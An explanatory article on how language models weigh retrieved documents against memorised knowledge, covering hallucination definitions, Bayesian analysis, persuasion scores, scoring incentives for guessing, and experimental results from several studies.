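# When a language model's memory overrides the documents it is given, and how its claims are checked against evidence

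## Two sources of an answer, and two ways to be wrong

A large language model can draw on two sources when it answers a question. One is its memory, or parametric knowledge, which it learned in training and stores in its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. The other is the context, the text supplied with the question, such as a contract, a web page or search results. When the two give different answers, researchers call this a context-memory conflict. In memory override, the model answers from memory despite the conflicting text. Context override is the reverse error, in which the model follows a wrong text even though its memory is correct.

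Suppose a shop's handbook sets a refund period of 45 days. The shop runs an assistant built on a language model, and the assistant's software adds the handbook page to the prompt whenever an employee asks about refunds. The model's training data included many return policies, most of them with a 30-day limit. When an employee asks how long customers have, the model answers "30 days".

### From prompt to answer

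Jurafsky and Martin's textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (2026) defines a language model as a system that predicts the next word from the words before it. More precisely, the model predicts tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A program picks one, appends it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. The model answers a question by the same procedure, starting with text that contains the question. After "Who wrote 'The Origin of Species'?" and a marker that an answer comes next, "Charles" gets a high probability. Once "Charles" has been added to the text, "Darwin" gets a high probability too.

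Training sets these probabilities. In the first and largest stage, pretraining, the model predicts each next token in an enormous body of text, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make the correct token more likely. The model learns facts as a by-product, because knowing who wrote *A Room of One's Own* helps it predict sentences about that book. It learns habits in the same way. Suppose that, with no handbook in the prompt, the model gives "30" a 60% probability as the refund period, "14" 15% and "45" 2%. That distribution is its prior. Because this shop's handbook was never in the training data, the prior reflects only a regularity about shops in general, but a regularity can affect the next token's probabilities as much as a fact can.

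Jurafsky and Martin's chapter *Information Retrieval and Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) lists the drawbacks of answering from memory alone: the answers are often wrong, the model was not trained on private documents, and it has no information from after its training. *Memory vs. Context?* (Fouilhé, Asher and Muller, 2026) gives a recent example of outdated information. Spain beat Argentina, football's reigning world champions, in the 2026 final, but a model with older training data will keep naming Argentina as champions unless someone puts the result into the prompt.

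Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) automates that. A retriever, which is a search engine, first returns the handful of passages most relevant to the question. A program then builds a prompt out of the passages, the question, and an instruction such as "Based on these texts, answer this question". The model generates from this prompt as it would from any other. If q is the question, R(q) the retrieved passages and xᵢ the i-th token, then

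p(x₁, …, xₙ) = ∏ᵢ p(xᵢ | R(q), instruction, q, x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

The setting is open-book when the prompt includes R(q). Removing R(q) and the instruction that refers to it makes the setting closed-book, where the model has only its memory.

The formula also shows why RAG doesn't guarantee an answer that matches the documents. The retrieved passages are another input to the probabilities, and no step copies the number from the handbook. The same weights that put 60% on "30" also process the handbook page, and the page has to make "45" more likely than "30". If the model generates "30" anyway, it generates the rest of its answer from text that includes "30", and may well go on to explain the 30-day rule fluently.

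### Support and truth

An answer can agree with the handbook and still be wrong about the shop. An answer is faithful if the supplied text supports every claim in it, even if that text is false. A claim is factually correct if it is true of the world, with or without support from the supplied text. Benchmarks such as Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues' *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) score the two separately.

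"Supports" usually means "entails". A text entails a claim if a careful reader of the text would conclude that the claim is true, and contradicts it if the reader would conclude that it is false. If the reader could conclude neither, the verdict is "not enough information". The handbook entails "a coat bought 40 days ago can still be returned", although the number 40 appears nowhere in it. It contradicts "the refund period is 30 days". The verdict on "the shop also refunds the delivery charge" is "not enough information".

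Small changes in wording can change the verdict on a claim. The handbook entails "A customer can return goods 30 days after purchase", since day 30 falls within the 45, but a checker that only compares numbers would reject it. Answers also often contain more than one claim. The handbook supports only the first half of "You have 45 days, and the shop refunds delivery too", which makes the whole answer unfaithful. In *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025) leave it to the evaluation's designer to decide how to split an answer into claims, but they insist that the split preserve hedges, because "X is likely true" is a different claim from "X is true".

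In practice, the shop honours the 45 days. It also refunds delivery charges, a policy that isn't in the handbook. The handbook puts the returns desk on the second floor, but the desk moved downstairs after the handbook was printed.

| | True of the shop | False of the shop |
|---|---|---|
| **The handbook supports the claim** | "The refund period is 45 days." | "The returns desk is on the second floor." |
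| **The handbook does not support the claim** | "The shop also refunds the delivery charge." | "The refund period is 30 days." |

The lower left cell can also hold a stranger case than the delivery charge, an answer that is true but contradicts the document. If the shop had cut its refund period to 30 days last week without reprinting the handbook, "30 days" would be true but unfaithful, while "45 days" would be faithful but false. *FaithBench* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2024) gives a similar example, in which a passage says that water has a smell, so the statement "water is odorless" is unfaithful but correct. Memory override can therefore produce a true answer, but it is still a failure if the task was to report what the handbook says. People also don't always want a model to follow the text. Fouilhé and colleagues point out that a model should also withstand false information that an attacker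 has planted in its prompt.

### Which cells count as hallucination

The popular word for all this is "hallucination", and authors apply it to different cells of the table.

Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, use "hallucination" for the whole bottom row. They count any part of a summary that the source document does not support, and call it a "factual hallucination" if it happens to be true. For example, one of their systems wrote of the "2016" London mayoral election when summarizing an article that never gave the year. The year was correct but still counted as a hallucination. When they had people annotate one-sentence summaries of 500 BBC articles, more than 70% of the summaries contained hallucinations. Over 90% of the material brought in from outside the article was false, so the true-but-unsupported cell was nearly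 empty for the systems of 2020. Even so, Maynez and colleagues argued for tolerating true additions that improve a summary. Bao and colleagues build that tolerance into their labels by calling an unsupported claim "benign" if a reader would accept or welcome it. They use a further label for spans whose status is open to dispute.

Other definitions go by the right-hand column. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) uses "hallucinations" to mean "plausible falsehoods", and Jurafsky and Martin use the term for responses unfaithful to the facts of the world. Taken literally, both definitions include the returns desk answer, which the model copied accurately from the handbook, and exclude the delivery charge answer. *HAD* (2025), a paper on detecting hallucinations, has the widest definition. It counts any output that is factually wrong or unfaithful to the context,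 which covers every cell but the first.

*HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) defines a hallucination as output inconsistent with the model's training data or input, whether or not the output is true. In one of the paper's examples, a document places the 2024 Olympics on Mars, and a model that reads it and answers "Paris" to a question about the document has hallucinated. In another, a model whose training data ends in September 2023 names Tokyo as the latest host. That model is out of date but has not hallucinated. By the same definition, the answer "30 days" in the shop example is a hallucination when the handbook page is in the prompt, but arguably not when the page is missing, because the answer fits the return policies in the training data.

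In law the citation matters as much as the claim. *Hallucination-Free?* (2024), a test of commercial legal research tools, counts a response as hallucinated if it is incorrect, or if it is correct but cites a source that does not support it. It counts a correct response with no citation as "incomplete". The vendors had looser standards. LexisNexis advertised "linked hallucination-free legal citations", which was true only in the sense that the links led to real documents.

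Liu and colleagues explain the disagreement by arguing that every definition assumes a reference world against which to judge claims and a policy for which source takes precedence when sources conflict. Given both, each claim is true, false or unknown, and only the false ones are hallucinations. If the reference world is the handbook, "30 days" is false and the claim about the delivery charge is unknown. If it is the shop's actual practice, the claim about the returns desk also becomes false and the one about the delivery charge becomes true. A headline such as "40% fewer hallucinations" can therefore describe quite different improvements, depending on choices its author may never have written down.

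### Failures that look like memory override

The employee who gets "30 days" will probably complain that the model ignored the handbook, which is one possible cause. The retriever may also have returned the page on opening hours and missed the page on refunds, leaving the model with only its memory to answer from. In agent-based RAG, where the system decides when to search, it may not have searched at all. Or the retriever may have returned the policy of the shop's online branch, in which case the model reported that page accurately but still gave the employee the wrong number.

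A model can also invent an answer. If the employee asks which manager signs off refunds, the model may supply a name even though neither the handbook nor the training data contains one. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, a large open model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong. Invented answers often change from one attempt to the next, while stored answers tend to stay the same. The difference is one of degree, though, because the refund prior was also only a habit, one that strongly favored a single answer.

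Real errors can combine several faults. In the legal study, Lexis+ AI was asked about notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional. It returned *Luther v. Locke*, a real case by a different judge, and attributed it to Wilgarten. The search had probably picked up the case because the names were similar. Both the search and the writing failed, and memory override need not have played any part.

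A three-step test separates these failures. The tester first asks the question several times without any document. The tester then pastes the right page into the prompt by hand, which removes the search engine from the test, and asks again. Finally, the tester changes the figure on the page, say to 60 days, and asks once more.

| What is going wrong | No document | Handbook page (45 days) | Altered page |
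|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing: the model uses the page | 30 | 45 | 60 |
| Memory override | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| The search never found the page | 30 | 45 | 60 |
| The model reads another page in the prompt (14 days) | 30 | 14 | 14 |
| Invention (the manager's name) | a new name each time | a new name each time | the name that the tester added |

A failed search looks like good behaviour here because pasting in the page fixes the problem. If the competing page also listed 30 days, its row would match the one for memory override, and the tester would have to change or remove that page too to tell the two apart.

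Results are misleading unless the test first checks what the model can answer from memory. Fouilhé and colleagues gave 31 models false statements such as "The capital of Poland is London" and asked for the fact in question. When asked who wrote a book, some small models almost never answered from memory, which looks like obedience to the prompt. But without the false statement, the GPT-2 models and the Pythia models of up to 2.8 billion parameters could not name a single author, so they had no memory to override. *FIDES* (2026), which builds conflicts by editing passages, discards any question that the model cannot answer without a document. A missing or weak memory was the most common reason for rejecting a test item, at 38%.

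Stopping after the second step can miss memory override. *ConflictRAG* (2026) detects conflicts by comparing the closed-book answer with the open-book one and defers to the documents where they differ. In the memory override row, both answers are 30, so the comparison finds no conflict even though the model has disregarded the page. Altering the page also helps show whether the model used it. If the handbook's period had really been 30 days, a correct "30" would be no evidence that the model had used the page.

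Scoring needs a separate category for answers that match neither the model's memory nor the document. *ClashEval* (2024) sorts responses into prior (the model's answer from memory), context and neither. On questions where only the document was right, GPT-4o kept to its prior 4.1% of the time and gave some third answer 5.6% of the time. Counting every wrong answer as memory override would have put the rate at 9.7%, more than double the actual figure.

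Testing with one phrasing of the question is also not enough. When Fouilhé and colleagues replaced the question with an opening like "Of course, the capital of Poland is", the share of memorised answers from one model, Qwen3-14B, changed by 95 percentage points. Altered pages also contain conflicts that the tester created. Augenstein (2025), in *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge*, reports that such conflicts are rare in documents from real searches, so a model's failure rate on altered pages does not show how often its users get wrong answers.

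## What probability theory says about memory, documents and guessing

### Weighing a prior against a document

Memory override can be reasonable, since even a careful person sometimes disbelieves a document. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities given evidence, shows when. To apply it, one multiplies each possible answer's prior, meaning its probability before reading the document, by the probability that the document would read as it does if that answer were true, and then compares the products.

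Suppose the prior in the refund example is stronger than before, with 0.90 on 30 days and 0.02 on 45. We ignore all other answers. The handbook page gives 45 days, and pages like it are right 95% of the time, so if the true period is 45 days, the chance that the page gives 45 is 0.95. The calculation also needs the chance that the page gives 45 when the true period is 30 days, which the 5% error rate doesn't determine.

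Suppose the errors scatter evenly over ten wrong values. Each value then gets 0.5%, and 45 days wins:

P(45 | page) = (0.02 × 0.95) / (0.02 × 0.95 + 0.90 × 0.005) = 0.019 / 0.0235 ≈ 0.81

Now suppose the errors nearly always take one form, 45 printed for 30, perhaps because the printer keeps reusing a sister company's template. The chance of a false 45 rises to about 5%, and 30 days wins:

P(30 | page) = (0.90 × 0.05) / (0.90 × 0.05 + 0.02 × 0.95) = 0.045 / 0.064 ≈ 0.70

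The prior, the page and the error rate are the same in both cases. The prior odds of 30 days against 45 are 0.90/0.02, or 45 to 1 (the match with the 45 days is a coincidence). The likelihood ratio, which measures how strongly the page favours 45 days, is 0.95/0.005 = 190 in the first case and 0.95/0.05 = 19 in the second. The model should follow the page whenever this ratio exceeds the prior odds. The two are equal when about 2.1% of the pages from shops with a 30-day period print 45.

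A model is therefore sometimes right to override a document, depending on how strong the prior is, how reliable the document is, and which mistakes such documents tend to contain. In the second case, a model that always deferred to the page would be wrong 70% of the time, an error called context override. A photocopy of that page would add no evidence, but a second page giving 45 days would make that figure the more likely answer if its errors were independent of the first page's, because the two likelihood ratios multiply to 361.

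All of this assumes that the employee wants the shop's actual policy. If the employee is asking what the handbook says, the page can't be wrong, so the chance of a false 45 is zero and the prior should have no influence.

### Measuring how far a document moves a model

A trained model does not come with a stated likelihood ratio, but researchers can compare its answer probabilities with and without a given text. Du, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues (2024), in *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models*, turned that comparison into two scores. The persuasion score of a context c for a question q is

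ψ(c, q) = Σₐ p(a | c, q) log [ p(a | c, q) / p(a | q) ]

where the sum runs over all answers a. This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a common measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another, and with natural logarithms its unit is the nat. A score of zero means that the context changed nothing. The baseline p(a | q) is the model's answer distribution averaged over contexts. For an ideal reasoner that average equals the prior, so the refund page's score follows from the figures above: about 2.6 nats if misprints scatter and 0.5 if they nearly always turn 30 into 45.

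The susceptibility score belongs to the question, and so to the person, place or shop that it asks about. It averages the persuasion score over contexts:

χ(q) = Σ꜀ p(c) ψ(c, q) = H(A | q) − H(A | C, q)

H is entropy, the amount of uncertainty in a distribution, so χ is the average reduction in uncertainty about the answer A once the model has a context C. Du and colleagues expected χ to be low for familiar names. For example, a model that has learned the *Harry Potter* books should give less weight to "Harry hugged Voldemort" as evidence of friendship than to "Susie hugged Alia".

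The experiment used six Pythia models, a family of open models whose training data is public, with questions on 122 topics, real and invented names, and 600 short contexts per topic. In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, real names had significantly lower susceptibility than invented ones on 73 of the 122 topics for open questions and on 61 for yes-no questions. Susceptibility also fell as a name and its answer appeared together more often in the training data, though the correlation was weak (−0.23). A clearer pattern was that very familiar names were seldom highly susceptible, while unfamiliar names varied. Adding "Definitely" to a context tended to make it more persuasive for yes-no questions. A Bayesian reader would give the emphasis extra weight only if emphatic sources were more often right.

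The scores have limits as a measure of memory override. Du and colleagues approximated each answer by its first token, which cannot distinguish answers that start with the same token, and the results depend on which contexts they sampled. The persuasion score also doesn't measure direction, so a handbook page that moved the model from "30" to "14" could score as highly as one that moved it to "45". For open questions, only 59% of topics showed significantly higher scores for contexts whose answer the model adopted than for contexts whose answer it did not. *How Persuasive is Your Context?* (Nguyen, Du and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with a targeted persuasion score, which measures how far a context shifts the model's answers toward a chosen target. It uses the Wasserstein distance, which is roughly the work needed to reshape one distribution into another.

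### Why training produces guesses

The Bayesian calculation starts from a prior that someone has reason to hold. Models also give specific answers with almost no basis, such as the three wrong birthdays DeepSeek-V3 gave for Adam Kalai. Kalai and colleagues trace such answers first to pretraining and then to how developers grade models.

Their argument about pretraining compares generating statements with classifying them. Divide all plausible statements into a valid set V and an error set E. A classifier faces a test in which half the items are valid statements from the training distribution and half are errors drawn at random, and it must label each one. Any language model can serve as the classifier: accept a statement if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of errors, and reject it otherwise. Kalai and colleagues prove that

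generation error rate ≥ 2 × classification error rate − |V|/|E| − δ

The classifier can make two kinds of mistake. It can accept a falsehood, and each one it accepts makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test but more than 1/|E| of the model's output, so it is at least twice as common in the output as in the test. It can also reject a valid statement because the model gives it too low a probability. Miscalibration, δ, is the difference between the total probability that the model gives to statements above the threshold and the total that the training text gives them. If δ is small, the two totals below the threshold are also close. The few valid statements there can account for only a little of the model's probability, and the rest must fall on falsehoods.

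For a birthday that never appeared in training, a model might give each of 365 dates the same probability. That probability, 1/365, is below the threshold of 1/364, so the classifier rejects every date, including the true one, and gets half the test wrong. The bound implies a generation error rate of at least 363/364, and the actual rate is 364/365.

Pretraining tends to keep δ small because its objective penalises miscalibration. If rescaling the probabilities above the threshold would improve the model's predictions, training has not finished. The bound therefore holds even if every sentence in the training data is true.

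An earlier paper by Kalai and Vempala, *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, linked a model's factual errors to facts seen only once in training. It used an estimate that goes back to Alan Turing. In a random sample, the share of items that occur exactly once approximates the chance that the next draw will be something new. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear once, roughly 20% of the birthdays that come up later will be ones the model has never seen. A calibrated model still produces dates for them as often as the training text would, and nearly all those dates are wrong, so the expected error rate is at least about 20%. The 2025 theorem, which adds prompts and "I don't know" answers, subtracts several corrections from this minimum. With a hundred million training examples and no miscalibration, they lower the guaranteed minimum to about 18%.

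The rule covers arbitrary facts, which follow no pattern. It has little bearing on country capitals, which recur constantly, and it doesn't account for invented book and article references. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the *Nature* version of their paper, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) point out that authors publicise their work in many places, so few references should appear only once. They suggest that the network represents titles poorly. Memory override is probably also a failure of the model, since the right answer is in the prompt and copying it is a learnable pattern.

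### Why grading rewards them

After pretraining, developers train models further to give useful and honest answers, which reduces hallucination. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests work against this effort by rewarding guesses. A typical benchmark gives one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or an "I don't know", so guessing a person's birthday, with a 1 in 365 chance of being right, has a higher expected score than abstaining. Nine of the ten influential benchmarks they reviewed gave no credit for abstaining.

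They illustrate the effect with two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions:

| | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |

o4-mini is more accurate than GPT-5-mini, but if each error subtracted a point, it would score −56.2 per hundred questions, against −4.8 for GPT-5-mini. Search doesn't remove the incentive to guess under accuracy scoring, because a guess can still earn a point whenever retrieval finds no answer.

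The remedy is an old one from school exams. Choose a confidence threshold t, and let a correct answer earn 1 point, an abstention 0, and a wrong answer −t/(1 − t). A model whose answer has probability p of being right expects to score

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

This is positive when p(1 − t) > (1 − p)t. Adding pt to both sides leaves p > t, so answering pays only when confidence exceeds the threshold. Applied to the refund question, the rule gives:

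| Threshold t | Penalty for an error | Scattered misprints (81% for 45 days) | 45 usually printed for 30 (70% for 30 days) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | "45 days" | "30 days" |
| 0.5 | 1 | "45 days" | "30 days" |
| 0.75 | 3 | "45 days" | abstain |
| 0.9 | 9 | abstain | abstain |

(The 2025 preprint prints a penalty of 2 for t = 0.75. The formula gives 3, as in *Nature*.)

Earlier researchers had used penalties of this kind. Kalai and colleagues add that the question should state the penalty, and that the main benchmarks should adopt the scheme, since few developers compete on separate hallucination tests. Stating the penalty is not enough to make a model follow the rule. When Kalai and colleagues told four leading models from Google, OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic that each error would lose the equivalent of 3 or 9 points, all four scored below zero, which was worse than if they had never answered.

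### Objections, and what the theory leaves out

Wei Xing argues in a ScienceAlert essay that better scoring won't be enough, because users want confident answers and estimating uncertainty takes more computation than guessing. Both are further incentives to guess, and they give reason to doubt that companies will adopt the remedy, but they don't contradict the analysis of scoring. Kalai and colleagues concede that people rarely attach a confidence threshold to a real question, so a test without one is closer to ordinary use.

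InfoQ's *OpenAI Study Investigates the Causes of LLM Hallucinations and Potential Solutions* (2025) also brings up the dispute over what counts as a hallucination. This dispute has little effect on the theorem, because E can be any set of errors. If hallucination means output without a basis in the training data, the bound still holds, since the proof assumes that all the training data is valid and a false statement can have no basis in it.

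The scoring scheme is more open to criticism. It marks answers only as right, wrong or abstained, so it has no category for "probably 45 days, but check with the manager", and it penalises a slightly wrong date as much as a dangerously wrong dose. The evidence linking grading to behaviour is also indirect. The benchmark review shows what the tests reward, but not how much of any model's guessing comes from developers trying to score well on them.

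Probability theory leaves a larger gap for context-memory conflict, because it does not predict how a trained network will weigh a handbook page against its memory. Bayes' rule gives the right weighting once someone supplies the reliabilities, the persuasion score describes a shift after it has happened, and the error bounds count mistakes without distinguishing their sources. Even a perfect base model would follow the page as often as writers in its training text stick to a figure given earlier, which may have little to do with how often handbooks are right. Real networks only approximate such a model, and later training changes them again, so their weighting has to be measured by experiment.

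### Is hallucination unavoidable?

Several papers claim to prove that hallucination is inevitable. Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, define hallucination as any disagreement between a model and a "ground truth" function, both of which a computer program could calculate. They show that no model can learn every such function, so any model used as a general problem solver will sometimes be wrong. The standard proof of such a claim is a diagonal argument. The possible models and questions are listed, and the truth is defined so that the first model is wrong on the first question, the second on the second, and so on, which means every model in the list is wrong on at least one question.

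Under this definition, "I don't know" also counts as a failure because it differs from the true answer. The proof therefore concerns models that must answer everything, and it does not show how often they fail. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) accepts that such errors are inevitable but argues that their probability can be tiny.

As *Innovation* (2026) explains, Kalai and Vempala's original result assumes a different setting, with no prompts and no notion of truth beyond the source of the training documents. In that setting, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates if it gives any probability to a statement absent from Wikipedia, even a true one. The result does not cover a model answering from a handbook page.

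The strong claim that hallucination is inevitable fails once a system is allowed to abstain. Kalai and colleagues describe a system that answers from a calculator and a fixed database of questions and answers, replies "I don't know" to everything else, and so never hallucinates. Their bound implies that this system must be badly calibrated as a predictor of text, which is why they call hallucination inevitable only for base models, which have had only pretraining.

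A system can avoid every error by never answering, and *Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability* (2026) examines how much it can answer while still making no errors. Computability theory sets a limit. For programs that each print 0, print 1 or run forever, no procedure that always finishes can give the right output for every program that prints something. A procedure that always finishes and never errs must therefore abstain on some questions that have answers. The answer to the refund question, by contrast, is a number on a page in the prompt, and no theorem here makes it impossible for a model to read it correctly.

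## Experiments that set a document against the model's memory

The basic experiment has changed little since 2021. As in the three-step test of the refund assistant, researchers first record the model's answer without any document. They then supply a text with a different answer and count how often the model gives the text's answer, its earlier answer or something else. Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, condensed the counts into a memorization ratio:

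M = m / (m + c)

Here m is the number of answers from memory and c is the number that match the text. The ratio runs from 0, for a model that always follows the text, to 1, for a model that never does. The formula leaves out answers that match neither, so a model can have a low ratio and still get most questions wrong.

Results vary widely. One of the models tested by Longpre and colleagues went back to its memorised answer in up to 75% of cases, whereas *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) found that Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed a lone false sentence 99.1% of the time. Models changed a great deal between the two studies, but so did the way researchers identified what a model had memorised, wrote the false text and worded the request.

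### Finding the memory

Longpre and colleagues kept only the questions that a model answered correctly from the unaltered passage. If the altered passage no longer mentions Germany and the model still answers "Germany", the answer must come from memory. A low ratio is harder to interpret, because the model may never have memorized an answer. Their main model's ratio was 29.5% on questions from its own training set, but only 1.5% on new questions whose answers never appeared in that set.

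Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, used a stricter filter. They asked each model for an answer and a background passage supporting it, then gave the passage back and repeated the question. They dropped the question if the answer changed, which removed between 2.3% and 16.6% of the questions from PopQA, a set of short factual questions, depending on the model.

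In *Task Matters*, Sun, Bai and Dredze (2026) started with questions that had at least two defensible answers. They counted an answer as the model's belief only if the model accepted it and rejected the alternatives under several phrasings. This left 7,250 questions for GPT-5.2 and 177 for OLMo2-7B, a small open model.

Jeripity Venkata applied no such filter to 450 PopQA questions. Without a document, the five models answered 40% to 62% of them correctly, so some of the "memories" were probably guesses, which a document should easily displace.

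### Clumsy and fluent falsehoods

Longpre and colleagues tested T5, a Google model, after training it further to answer questions from a retrieved passage. A program located the answer in each passage and replaced every mention of it with another name, date or number. One altered passage stated that the United States had declared war on Taiwan on April 6, 1917, but the model still answered "Germany". The version trained on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, gave the original answer in up to 20% of cases. The version trained on NewsQA, a set of questions about news articles, did so in up to 75%.

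Many other answers matched neither the document nor the model's memory. For example, after one substitution, a passage stated that "El Pollo Loco" means "Chile" (it means "the crazy chicken"), and the model answered "the oiled bird".

The altered passages were often poor evidence. Human graders found that the new answer fitted its sentence grammatically in 84% of cases, compared with 98% for the originals. Even a grammatical swap leaves clues to the old answer. Xie and colleagues give the example of a sentence that calls London the capital of the USA and then mentions the Washington Monument. Given this sentence, ChatGPT answered "Washington D.C."

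T5 also relied more on memory after Longpre and colleagues trained it on less relevant passages. Training it on passages that always contained the answer sharply reduced that reliance. This is roughly consistent with Bayes' rule, since a reader whose documents have often been useless has reason to give new ones less weight.

Xie and colleagues replaced the clumsy edits with passages written from scratch. They picked a false answer and had ChatGPT write a passage supporting it. A second model, trained to recognise entailment, checked that the passage supported the false answer. One passage described Néma as the capital of the Kingdom of France and cited a government website and a royal palace. The eight models tested had to choose between the answer they gave from memory, the false answer and "uncertain".

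On PopQA, when two such passages both contradicted the model's memory, the memorization ratio was 3.7% for ChatGPT, 8.9% for GPT-4 and 15.8% for Google's PaLM 2. The same models had often answered from memory when the false text was made by swapping names, so the change since 2021 isn't due only to newer models. The researchers read 50 of the cases in which a model answered from memory despite a fluent passage. In most, the passage either contradicted common sense or didn't directly contradict the model's memory.

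Fouilhé and colleagues made a similar comparison on 31 open models in 2026. They replaced a bare false sentence with a fluent passage of about 120 tokens making the same claim. The share of answers that followed the text rose in every model, by a median of 19 percentage points. In Qwen3-Base-8B it went from 39% to 97%.

Length explains part of the rise in some models. With only a bare false sentence, Pythia-2.8B chose the false capital 29% of the time. Inserting a paragraph about plant cells between that sentence and the question raised the figure to 93%. But the same paragraph made many other models less likely to follow the sentence, by as much as 39 percentage points in one of the Ministral models. So outside the Pythia family, the content of the fluent passage mattered more than its length.

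### Confident memories and unlikely documents

Under Bayes' rule, a model should resist a document more when the model's prior is strong or the document's figure is hard to believe. *ClashEval* tested both predictions with 1,294 questions on drug doses, news, Olympic records, years, names and places. It altered the correct answer in each document by varying amounts, multiplying doses, records and news figures by factors from 0.1 to 10 and moving years by up to a century. The name Bob Green might become Rob Greene, Bilgorn Grevalle or Blob Lawnface.

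Both predictions held. The further a value lay from the truth, the less often models adopted it. Models also followed the document less when they had given their closed-book answer a high probability. A rise of 10 percentage points in that probability went with a fall of 1 to 4.5 points in following, depending on the subject. The weighing was still far from reliable, as the error rates show:

| Model | Follows the document when only its memory is right | Keeps its memory when only the document is right |
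|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 31.3% | 4.2% |
| Claude Sonnet | 40.1% | 5.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 49.0% | 7.4% |
| Llama 3 8B | 52.9% | 4.1% |
| GPT-4o | 60.8% | 4.1% |
| GPT-3.5 | 62.6% | 5.7% |

Context override was therefore much more common than memory override in all six models. The paper's headline figure, that wrong documents displace correct answers more than 60% of the time, applies only to GPT-4o and GPT-3.5. Claude Opus made that mistake about half as often as GPT-4o, and it was no more likely than GPT-4o to keep its own wrong answer when the document was correct.

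In a separate run, adding four related documents to the prompt cut GPT-4o's rate of following the wrong document from 58% to 38%. The extra documents also made models less likely to follow the correct document, most noticeably Claude Opus, whose rate fell from 90% to 78%.

Longpre and colleagues had seen an extreme form of the plausibility effect. They sometimes replaced a date or number in the document with a name, which made the text nonsensical. The model then gave its original answer at least 83% of the time on questions like those in its training data.

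### When the old answer is also in the prompt

Search engines often return documents that disagree. To imitate this, Xie and colleagues showed each model two passages, one supporting its answer from memory and one contradicting it. ChatGPT kept its answer 43% of the time and GPT-4 65% of the time, far more often than when all the evidence contradicted their answers. With two contradicting passages and one supporting passage, GPT-4 still kept its answer half the time.

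A preference for memory, which Xie and colleagues call confirmation bias, isn't necessarily a mistake here. If two equally reliable passages disagree, their likelihood ratios cancel and only the prior remains, so a Bayesian reader would choose the memory answer every time. The passage supporting that answer was the model's own earlier writing and so added no independent evidence, but nothing in the prompt indicated this.

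The effect of passage order is harder to justify. Llama 2 7B chose the answer from its memory 33% of the time when the passage supporting that answer came first and 83% of the time when it came second. PaLM 2 also favoured the later passage, while ChatGPT slightly favoured the earlier one.

*Studying Large Language Model Behaviors Under Context-Memory Conflicts With Real Documents* (Kortukov, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2024) tested models on real documents instead of artificial ones. According to Sun and colleagues' summary, models corrected their wrong answers more reliably than the artificial tests had suggested, but they were more likely to keep a wrong answer if it appeared anywhere in the text. If a model remembers a 30-day limit for refunds, a handbook page that gives 45 days for refunds and 30 days for exchanges would therefore carry more risk than one that mentions only the 45 days.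 Artificial substitution removes this risk because it deletes every mention of the original answer.

Jeripity Venkata compared three versions of a prompt, two of which included the model's earlier answer. In the first, a false sentence such as "The director of *Supercock* is David Nutter" came directly before the question. The second included a reminder of the model's earlier answer, with the words "You said". In the third, the question and the model's answer appeared as earlier turns in the conversation. The next message said that a new source disagreed, gave the false sentence and asked the question again.

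| Model | False sentence alone | After "You said" | After the model's own reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.1% | 94.2% | 85.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4% | 98.2% | 84.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.6% | 97.1% | 96.0% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.0% | 80.2% | 53.4% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7% | 70.0% | 72.5% |

The percentages show how often each model adopted the false answer. For Claude and GPT-5.5, having already answered changed this rate by roughly 14 points. DeepSeek returned to memory less than its drop suggests, since about a quarter of its replies in the last condition gave neither the false answer nor the one from memory.

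Jeripity Venkata attributes these drops to commitment, meaning that what the model remembers competes with the document once the model has stated it. The experiment doesn't isolate that cause, because the last prompt also warned the model of a disagreement, which could make it more cautious even if it hadn't already stated an answer. A fairer test would include the same warning without the earlier reply.

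The prompt also did not identify the source of the false sentence. The sentence was part of the user's message, so a model that accepted it may have been deferring to the user. *How Large Language Models Balance Internal Knowledge with User and Document Assertions* (2026) uses a design that can separate deference to the user from reliance on a document. It presents one assertion from the user and another from a document, in either order, and varies the instructions about which source to use.

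### Popular facts

Du and colleagues' susceptibility scores suggested that familiar facts are harder to displace, and the conversational test above points the same way. Jeripity Venkata sorted the questions into three equal groups by the monthly Wikipedia views of their subjects. After its own reply, Claude adopted the false answer for 95.3% of the least popular subjects and 71.7% of the most popular. For GPT-5.5 the figures were 94.6% and 71.0%. (The paper's discussion gives 94.6% as GPT-5.5's rate on popular facts, but its results table shows that this is the rate on obscure ones.)

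Across the five models, each 2.7-fold increase in page views reduced the odds of adopting the false answer by 31% to 40%. The effect in Gemini was too weak to hold in some of the alternative analyses. When the false sentence stood alone, popularity made little difference except in Llama, which adopted the false answer 94.7% of the time on obscure subjects and 72.0% of the time on popular ones.

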